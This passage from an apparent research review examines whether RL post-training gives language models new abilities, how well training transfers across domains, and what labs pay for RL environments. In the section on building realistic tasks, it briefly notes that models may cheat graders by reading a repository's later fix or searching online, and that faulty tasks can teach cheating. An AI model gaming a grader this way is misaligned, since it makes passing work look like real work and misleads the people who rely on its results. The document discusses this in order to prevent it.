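Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the usual benchmarks make it hard to detect new abilities gained through RL. If the base model can already solve most problems in a few hundred attempts, it has little need to learn anything new during RL, and averaging scores over easy and hard problems obscures what it does learn.

They therefore invented a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. It used 25 functions with meaningless names like func_16, each of which changed a string of text, for example by removing repeated letters. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function did, using supervised training on correct examples, and then hid the definitions. In the second stage, they trained the model with RL on single functions, on pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)), or on a mixture, and rewarded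 it only for the correct final string. They then tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the second stage, nested up to eight deep.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it near zero on three or more nested functions. RL on nested pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct attempts, never got above 2.6% on three functions when it used the same pairs.

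At five functions, the lead of the model trained on the mixture over the base model grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. This alone doesn't rule out the base model catching up at a larger k, since a lead can widen before it closes. But the kind of mistake the model made also changed after RL. Before RL, more than half of its failures on three functions came from ignoring the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors were in applying a single function.

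RL may instead have partly restored an old ability. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of nested code, and the first stage of the experiment, which used only single functions, may have trained the model to ignore nesting. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything in its pretraining data. According to the conference version, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning produced early gains and then stalled.

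Models don't always learn to combine skills through RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part arithmetic problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve with RL, even though it could do each part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy was still below 3% after 80 million tokens. A model that was first trained with supervision on combined functions started RL at 40 to 48% and reached 50 to 61% with half as many tokens.

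The starting success rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. The training tasks matter too. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, much as RL on single functions failed to teach nesting.

### Sudden learning from almost no successes

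Sun and colleagues turned Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model had seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any robot whose coloured tape contained a given pattern. The base model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

The model made no progress with ordinary GRPO because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. They continued training from that point but went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. They call the jump grokking, a term for sudden learning after a long period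 without visible progress.

A very low initial success rate would explain the long wait. Each step had 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of 0.01% the model would produce one complete solution every 13 steps on average. Once a few successes raise the rate, learning speeds up because the model has more successes to learn from. The base model's success rate may not have been exactly zero, since no successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.02%.

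Partial credit did not work on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The model's score on individual test cases rose a little and then levelled off, and it never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first helped when those puzzles involved matching patterns, but not when they involved comparing numbers, even though the two kinds were equally difficult.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past the same obstacle in mathematics with some help from a stronger model. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME and another benchmark. Ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which agrees with the finding of Yue and colleagues. In each round of their alternative method, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained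 it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then did RL on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Some of that gain must come from the stronger model, so the result supports combining distillation with RL more than it supports RL alone.

### Agents

In these experiments, the model writes its whole answer without feedback along the way. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might achieve more with agents, which get feedback between steps.

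Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL model solved 81. The two models differed on six questions, five of which only the RL model solved. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems without tools, a task that was not part of the training.

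The comparison with supervised training is more convincing. A model that imitated expert searches for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Zhai and colleagues found that RL mostly reinforced search strategies the base model already had and improved how the model used the search results.

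Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer effect on four benchmarks, including database queries and multi-turn coding. The RL models stayed ahead of their base models as k increased, but with few turns their lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter base model and its RL version in the same situations and compared their next actions. The RL version chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of situations in a grid-navigation game, so RL had not improved the typical action. Just after an error, though, the RL version chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. When both models continued from the same coding error, the RL version succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the base model in 22.9%.

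Better recovery from errors can matter a great deal in long tasks, because greater reliability at each step can make an agent able to complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected error ends the attempt. An agent that gets past each step 80% of the time finishes one attempt in 70,000. At 95%, it finishes one in 13. The first agent would almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts in a test, so the improvement would look like the discovery of a new skill, although the agent only became more reliable at steps it could usually manage before.

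These agent experiments weaken the case that the base model's pass@k sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve on the kind of task that labs now train on most. But the models were small, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

### What kind of ceiling RL has

A solution that appears once in thousands of attempts is also of little use until RL makes it reliable. If a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1, as in the rough estimate for software tasks, each success costs $100 to $1,000 at a success rate of one in 1,000, and someone still has to pick out the one good attempt. At a success rate of one half, each success costs $0.20 to $2. Where a program can check the result, as with a formal proof, a lab can sometimes pay for the extra attempts instead of more RL. For most other work, RL gives the user a new ability in practice, even if the base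 model technically had it.

RL seldom finds such rare solutions either. R1-Zero attempted each training question about 26 times, so if its success rate on a question were one in 1,000, it would have had a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once. But training on other questions can raise that rate. Sharpening can therefore lead to discovery, because a model that becomes reliable at easier tasks can start to succeed occasionally at harder ones and then learn from those successes. Shen and colleagues also found that in chess, RL led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before.

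The pass@k experiments support a practical ceiling for a given set of tasks and scoring method. They cannot establish an absolute ceiling, because a language model gives some tiny probability to any text, including every correct solution. With ordinary RL on the usual kinds of problems and a pass-or-fail score, pass@1 rises towards the base model's pass@k and probably not far beyond it. That leaves considerable room to improve reliability, but more compute on the same tasks won't remove the limit.

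Labs can move the limit by adding tasks that combine known skills, giving partial credit, supplying a few worked solutions or letting the model act over many turns. Each method has worked in at least one experiment with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, but some have failed in other experiments. All of them require more than compute. A lab with a large amount of unused RL compute can therefore expect to make its models more reliable fairly directly, but to give them new abilities it also needs a steady supply of tasks just beyond what the current model can do.

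## Experiments on whether training on one kind of task improves others

Problems from mathematics and programming contests could supply many of the training tasks that labs need. They are plentiful, and a program can check each answer at almost no cost, while realistic work tasks are expensive to build. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) gathered 118,000 distinct mathematics problems and 24,000 programming problems from public collections alone for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. If RL on such problems also made models better at useful work, a shortage of realistic tasks would matter much less, and labs could use their spare compute sooner. Redwood Research was doubtful about such transfer in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), because the very large recent gains in mathematics and competition programming seemed to carry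 over less well to other domains.

### Competition programming at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave an early and optimistic answer. It compares o1-ioi, a specialist, with o3, a general model. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further with RL on hard programming problems, and designed a selection procedure by hand for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model wrote thousands of candidate programs, and the system grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs and submitted up to 50 from the best-ranked groups. For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,024 attempts and submitted the 50 with the most reasoning.

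| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Points at IOI 2024 (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | – |
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the selection procedure | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi with it | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (early versions) | 2724 | 396 |

The extra RL on programming raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the hand-designed selection procedure raised it by another 407. o3 scored higher than o1 with both additions. During RL, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with the fast solution's, which replaced part of the selection procedure. But o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, so this doesn't show that general training beats specialised training at equal compute.

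Contest scores also depend heavily on how many attempts a system gets. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362 points, just enough for gold. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues later reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, then grouped and ranked them (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025).

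OpenAI then tested its models on software engineering tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects, o1-preview solved 8.1 percentage points more than GPT-4o, o1 another 8.6, and o3 another 22.8. On HackerRank Astra, which has 65 multi-file projects, o1-preview gained 10 points over GPT-4o, and o1 another 3. OpenAI concluded that the models' reasoning skills extend beyond programming contests. But it did not publish the mix of training tasks, so it may have trained o3 on software engineering directly. o1-ioi would have been a better test because it differs from o1 mainly in its extra programming RL, but OpenAI left it out of the SWE-bench comparison.

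The gain for o1-preview is easier to interpret, because OpenAI had not trained that model to edit files or run code. DeepSeek-R1 is a similar case, because its RL used mostly mathematics, coding and logic. In figures collected in *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified and R1 solved 49.2% with the same fixed workflow. Neither comparison is controlled, because the models in each pair also differ in other training. Still, both suggest that early reasoning training raised software engineering scores by 7 or 8 points, a modest gain compared with the rise from the 11th to the 62nd percentile on Codeforces between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

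### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment that trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other was trained by RL with GRPO and rewarded only for the right answer.

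| Test | Base model (%) | After imitation (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. Imitation also made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 20 published models, where those trained with RL kept or improved their other abilities much more often than those trained by imitation.

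The study's transfer index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tests, the RL model's index is about 80%. Most of that comes from ACPBench, where RL and imitation both multiplied the score by more than six. The similar jumps suggest that the base model had often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index is only about 15%, though RL still raised the average score on the other three reasoning tests by 9.5 points, compared with 0.9 for imitation.

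RL probably does less damage because it only reinforces text the model already writes, while imitation also teaches another model's style. Huan and colleagues compared word probabilities before and after training and found that RL had mostly changed those of words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation had also changed those of many irrelevant words. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its models were trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by RL, and they improved on standard mathematics tests during the RL stage.

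However, the result depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained both Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else.

The paper explains this by modelling RL as a change in how often a language model picks each solution strategy. In the idealised limit, RL keeps only the strategies that worked best on related training problems, in their original proportions. Suppose a model facing a new problem would pick strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favoured A and B. After RL, it would pick A 62.5% of the time and never pick C. It would then be more likely to solve the problem if the problem requires A, but unable to solve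 it if the problem requires C. Consistent with this, Qwen used an average of 3.2 different strategies in 16 answers to a question before RL and 2.7 after.

### Which domains gain from others

Cheng and colleagues used a dataset called Guru to test whether RL in one domain improves performance in others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on almost any domain. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly.

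Their explanation is that pretraining had already taught the models a lot about the first three domains, so almost any RL brought that knowledge out. Training on other domains also helped less when the tests were harder. It improved results on basic programming exercises and school-level mathematics, but much less on AIME or LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all on the hardest tests. This is discouraging for labs that want transfer to frontier work.

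Two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru, which includes these puzzles, scored 39%.

Other studies also find transfer is uneven. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on tasks that rely on knowledge. Training on knowledge-heavy tasks did help with mathematics and code, so transfer can be one-way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer between four domains and found improvements over the base model in nine of twelve pairings. Writing SQL database queries gained least from training on the other domains, and training on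 it made the mathematics result worse.

### Puzzles and games

A program can generate unlimited logic puzzles and games, so these would be an even better source of tasks than contests if the skills carried over. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models played simple competitive games against copies of themselves. This raised their scores on eight reasoning tests by up to 10%, more than imitating 25,000 games by expert players did. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output also improved.

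*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports that training on different puzzles improved different skills. Nonograms, in which the solver fills in a grid from clues about its rows and columns, brought the largest gains in geometry, while puzzles built on logical inference helped most with logic problems. Some puzzles improved performance in one area of mathematics but worsened it in another.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) criticizes earlier puzzle studies for either mixing mathematics into the training or using fairly easy tests. Its model trained only on puzzles, first with supervised training and then with RL. The share of hard olympiad problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is a large gain without any mathematics after pretraining, but it combines the effects of supervised training and RL.

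Games can also teach a model things that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of learning that a king beats a queen in a card game. A reward for winning reinforces this as readily as it reinforces careful planning. *Stratagem* therefore gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks transferable, and reports gains in mathematics and programming. The training signal then depends on a judgement about the reasoning, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made games attractive.

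### Gains that only look like transfer

Better formatting explains much of one widely cited result. In *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B to repair software and rewarded it for writing changes similar to those made by human developers. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 63.2% to 73.7% without any training on mathematics. But before this training, the model had often ignored the required answer format. It would have scored 70.9% if answers in another common format had also been accepted, so only 2.8 of the 10.5 points came from better mathematics.

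The other results were mixed. RL raised accuracy at predicting a program's output from 61.9% to 75.5%, but a model trained by imitation reached 75.1%. Scores on a hard test of using software libraries did not change. RL's clearest advantage was that it avoided the drops in score that imitation caused on several tests.

Gains from longer reasoning are harder to classify. If RL on mathematics teaches a model to think for longer about every question, its answers in other fields do improve, but a lab can get some of that improvement without more training by letting the model use more inference compute. Length does not explain every gain. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on programming also helped with mathematics, even though answers to programming problems got shorter during the training.

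Other researchers have found that Qwen models' mathematics scores can rise even when the RL rewards are random or wrong. An improvement in mathematics after training on puzzles may therefore have little to do with the puzzles. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much the puzzles contributed, and testing other model families would show whether the effect is specific to Qwen.

If test problems appear in the training data, RL could also make a model better at recalling their solutions, which would look like transfer. OpenAI guarded against this contamination by using contests held after its training data cutoff and by searching the data for the problems. New benchmarks offer similar protection.

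### From short problems to long agent tasks

Useful work often takes many steps with tools, while a contest problem needs a single answer. None of the controlled studies here trained a model only on contest problems and then tested it on long agent tasks. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, comes closest, but it started from short software repairs instead of contest problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B first on about 150 billion tokens of software data, then to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and finally with RL to write single repairs that passed a project's tests.

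They then adapted the model to work as an agent by training it to imitate recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fully trained version matched the base model's best result with only about a fiftieth of the agent data. After adaptation, it kept making progress beyond 70 rounds of action and response, while the base model levelled off at about 50.

RL accounts for only part of the improvement. The version trained on the software data but without RL caught up with the fully trained one after about 200 recorded sessions. When Yang and colleagues used the models as agents without any adaptation, the RL version did worse than the version from just before RL, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the format of single repairs. Training on short tasks can therefore prepare a model for long ones, but the model still has to learn to act as an agent.

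*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a clearer failure. A model trained on difficult reasoning problems without any examples of tool use did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on most agent tests, although both were given the same introduction to agent work. Adding tool-use data to pretraining closed much of the gap and made later RL more stable and more effective. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, found that reasoning and tool use can interfere with each other when they share parameters. Training a separate small add-on for each skill worked better than training them together.

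Transfer in the other direction is also limited. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), ordinary RL on simulated household tasks left mathematics and science scores roughly unchanged.

The strongest positive results come from training on agent tasks and testing on different agent tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code with a single pass over 1,700 expert-written tasks, about 14,000 rollouts. The reward was the share of requirements met, or zero if the model broke any existing feature that the tests covered. After training, the model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks.

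| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder tasks) | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (revised version of 3) | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Four of the benchmarks came out after Mehta and colleagues had collected their tasks, so contamination probably does not explain the gains. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, the model also operated through software it had not used in training. The median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98, so the model did not improve by working for longer.

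The base model's failed attempts on DeepSWE were usually close to success, with the median one passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one attempt, it built almost everything on a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After RL, the model more often checked each requirement, and it found ways to test its work when the task supplied no tests. For example, it wrote a compressor to test a file decompressor, although training had included no compressors. These habits are useful in many kinds of work.

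The study has weaknesses. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, and they did not train a second copy of the model on cheaper tasks for comparison. They ran each benchmark only once, and the model's score on SWE-Marathon rose from one task out of 20 to five, which could be chance. But the gains on the newer benchmarks, taken together, are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

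Surge AI's earlier *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) tests transfer to a more distant domain. Training on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, raised a Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model was better at forming a goal, keeping to it and checking the result. The paper notes that establishing the cause requires controlled comparisons. If the finding holds up, transfer may depend more on how a task requires the model to work than on the task's subject.

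### Whether more RL brings more transfer

Labs with spare compute need transfer between tasks to keep growing as they scale RL, but there is little evidence on whether it does. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and tested them in three other environments. Extending training from 150 to 300 steps raised the gain on Sokoban from 36 to 68 points, but the average success rate in the other environments barely changed, going from 22% to 21%. The success rate rose from 34% to 37% in one of them, a simulated online shop, and fell in the other two.

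The results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* are more encouraging. The paper fitted scaling curves to the first 200 steps of its Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Those 350 steps amount to about 2.9 million rollouts, more than half as many as in R1-Zero's run. When the model trained only on mathematics, its average score over all the tests kept rising roughly log-linearly, as predicted. When programming problems were added, the average began to level off. Predictions for individual programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

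The difficulty of the training problems can also affect how well a model does on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues compared RL on all their mathematics problems with RL on mainly the harder ones. Training on the harder set led to a higher score on AIME, a mathematics contest (21.7% against 15.8%), but a lower score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming (73.1% against 82.3%). If a lab moves to harder contest problems as its model improves, the model could therefore lose some ability elsewhere.

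Some of the transferable gains can also occur only once, because further RL cannot teach a model to answer in the right format, reason at length or check its work if it already does so reliably. Most of these experiments started from models with little or no RL, so a frontier model would probably gain less on other tasks from training on more contest problems. One exception is Kimi K2.7 Code, which was already a strong coding agent but still improved a great deal after a small amount of training on tasks that resembled the tests.

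### Conditions for transfer

Transfer requires shared sub-skills, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks share them. Mathematics and programming both benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning, and training on either improves the other. Training on them does not supply missing facts, which is consistent with its failure to help on knowledge-heavy tests. Tasks that look alike can require conflicting behaviour. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model to negotiate over calendars made it worse at bargaining over second-hand goods and job offers. The order of training also mattered, because later stages could strengthen or undo what the model had learned in earlier ones.

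A strong pretrained model also helps if its pretraining covered the skills the new task needs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suited the target task. The failures on Zebra puzzles and the AliceAI model's poor results as an agent fit this account. There are exceptions, since RL on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a planning task it rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's losses also show that a capable base model is not enough.

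Training on varied tasks helps prevent gaps in what a model learns, but it does not reliably improve performance on tasks outside the training mixture. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six domains together, it did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. But the mixture contained 3,000 problems from every domain, so this mainly shows that the domains did not interfere much with each other. Tests outside all six domains are more informative, and their results were mixed. On two of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, while a model trained on a narrower range of science and mathematics scored 39.6% and 19.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the Guru model matched or beat two models trained mainly on mathematics.

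For transfer between tasks, similar tools matter more than identical software or equal task length. Mehta and colleagues' model could use unfamiliar agent software because it had already learned to run commands, read the results and correct its work. The AliceAI model could reason but had too little experience of taking actions. Kimi-Dev shows that training on short tasks can help with much longer ones after some adaptation, which supports the idea of "horizon generalization". But going from a single repair to a long repair session is a much smaller jump than going from a contest problem to a week of software work.

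Contest problems therefore seem most useful early in RL, when a model still has general reasoning habits to learn. Nvidia's training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reflects this by moving from mathematics to programming and then to a separate RL stage for software engineering. That last stage would be unnecessary if skill at contest problems carried over fully.

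## Industry evidence on the supply of useful training tasks

Skill at contest problems carries over only partly to useful work, so labs also need training tasks that resemble that work. A new industry builds these tasks and sells them to labs, mostly under confidential contracts. Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer, smaller AI developers such as Cursor). Many of their figures come from sellers, who benefit if labs believe good tasks are scarce and worth a high price.

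### What a realistic task needs

A realistic task needs a starting state, tools, a goal and a grader. For software engineering, builders often start from a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. Suppose a calendar program used to crash on 29 February. The builder takes the version of the project from just before the fix and copies it into a container, an isolated software environment that a lab can start thousands of times. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. Its prompt describes the crash, much as a user's bug report would.

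The grader runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, such as one that opens the calendar on 29 February, failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and must still pass, so the model isn't rewarded for stopping the crash by breaking something else. A rollout scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The builder then has to close off ways to cheat. The project's stored history may include the later fix, and a model with web access might find the solution online. The builder also has to avoid tests so narrow that they would pass a program that handles only the one date they check, or so strict that they could reject a correct repair because it words an error message differently.

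Builders also have to match a task's difficulty to the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never succeeds, the lab can't tell whether the task is hard or broken unless a person solves it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30%, so that some of the hardest become learnable during training. They also suggested dropping a task once the model's success rate on it reaches about 70%.

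To train models on office work, builders make working copies of websites and programs, such as a spreadsheet or a travel site with invented listings. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task. Builders can also combine several programs in one environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes environments with a code editor, a browser and the messaging program Slack, in which a message can change the request while the model is working.

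### What labs pay

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The Chinese prices come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, and their dollar equivalents use a rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays the figure for Chinese labs' purchases from *Forbes*. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, *Forbes* got that figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs.

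| Item | Price or spending | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Seller; a neolab researcher agreed on the usual range |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Analysts |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One contract | $300,000–500,000 | Neolab researcher |
| One contract, per quarter | Often $1 million or more | Seller |
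| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two sellers |
| Anthropic's environments, for the year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion discussed | Press report |
| Six largest Chinese labs' purchases from US data companies | About $500 million a year | Two sellers |
| Record of a user's actions, China, 2026 | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–430) | Industry insiders |
| Record of a complete piece of work, China, 2026 | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | Industry insiders |

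These figures cover different products. A record of someone's work has no grader, so a lab can train a model to imitate it but needs a way to score new attempts before using it for RL. The $500 million covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. The $1 billion is what Anthropic planned to spend, and it may have spent more or less.

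By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic bought from more than a dozen suppliers, while OpenAI used fewer but spent more on data overall. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies, but 300 copies at $20,000 each would cost only $6 million. Larger data companies such as Surge AI and Mercor also sell environments. Labs build some themselves to avoid suppliers' profit margins and keep their plans secret.

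Investors expect the market to grow quickly. According to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, the valuation of AfterQuery, a data supplier, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the environment builder's backers. *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (Osawa) reports that a Chinese supplier reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders. Investors' confidence in future demand doesn't show that suppliers can produce enough good tasks.

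Quality is already a problem. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the workers with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier prepared the first 5% carefully and padded the rest. Buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to measure its effect, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

### When better tasks beat more compute

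Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering environments, argues that labs should pay much more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, valued compute at the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, since a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. They expected rollouts to grow from about 100,000 tokens to 500,000 within a year. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run would then use

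500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 of compute per task.

Over five research and production runs, the compute spent on one task comes to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending only $100 to build the task would waste much of that compute. In August 2025, they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Whether this is right depends on how much quality the extra money buys. Suppose a cheap task costs $100 and half of such tasks are sound, while a careful task costs $1,000 and 90% are sound. A faulty task uses as much compute as a sound one but teaches the model nothing. If C is the compute used on a task over its life, then

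cost per sound task = (building cost + C) / share of tasks that are sound.

| Compute per task over its life (C) | Cost per sound task, cheap | Cost per sound task, careful |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,160 | $1,644 |
| $1,025 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

Carefully built tasks are the better purchase once the lab spends more than about $1,000 of compute per task; below that, cheap tasks are better. At $2,400 of compute per task, a budget of $10 million pays for building and training on about 2,650 sound tasks if the lab buys carefully built ones, but only 2,000 if it buys cheap ones. Getting 2,650 sound tasks by buying cheap ones would take $13.2 million. Running more rollouts on the cheap tasks wouldn't help, because half would go to tasks the model can't learn from.

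Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 may be too high. It assumes 64 rollouts per task, the number Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1's training used, but DeepSeek reported 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the estimate to $600. A lab's own cost per token may also be well below the price it charges customers. Labs can remove some bad tasks after a few trial rollouts, though this won't reliably catch a grader that accepts bad work. On the other hand, the estimate omits the compute needed to update the model on the rollouts, and some faulty tasks do harm by teaching the model to cheat.

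The evidence on what labs chose is mixed. The usual price of $200 to $2,000 is below the few thousand dollars that Mechanize predicted. Mechanize's own *How bad data teaches models to write* describes labs as wanting very large numbers of cheaper environments and paying more per test case for evaluations. Errors in evaluations do more harm because researchers rely on the results to make decisions. But Erdil and colleagues also predicted that suppliers would rely more on full-time experts, and this is happening at Handshake AI, which employs about 800 of them according to 虎嗅网.

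### How graders fail

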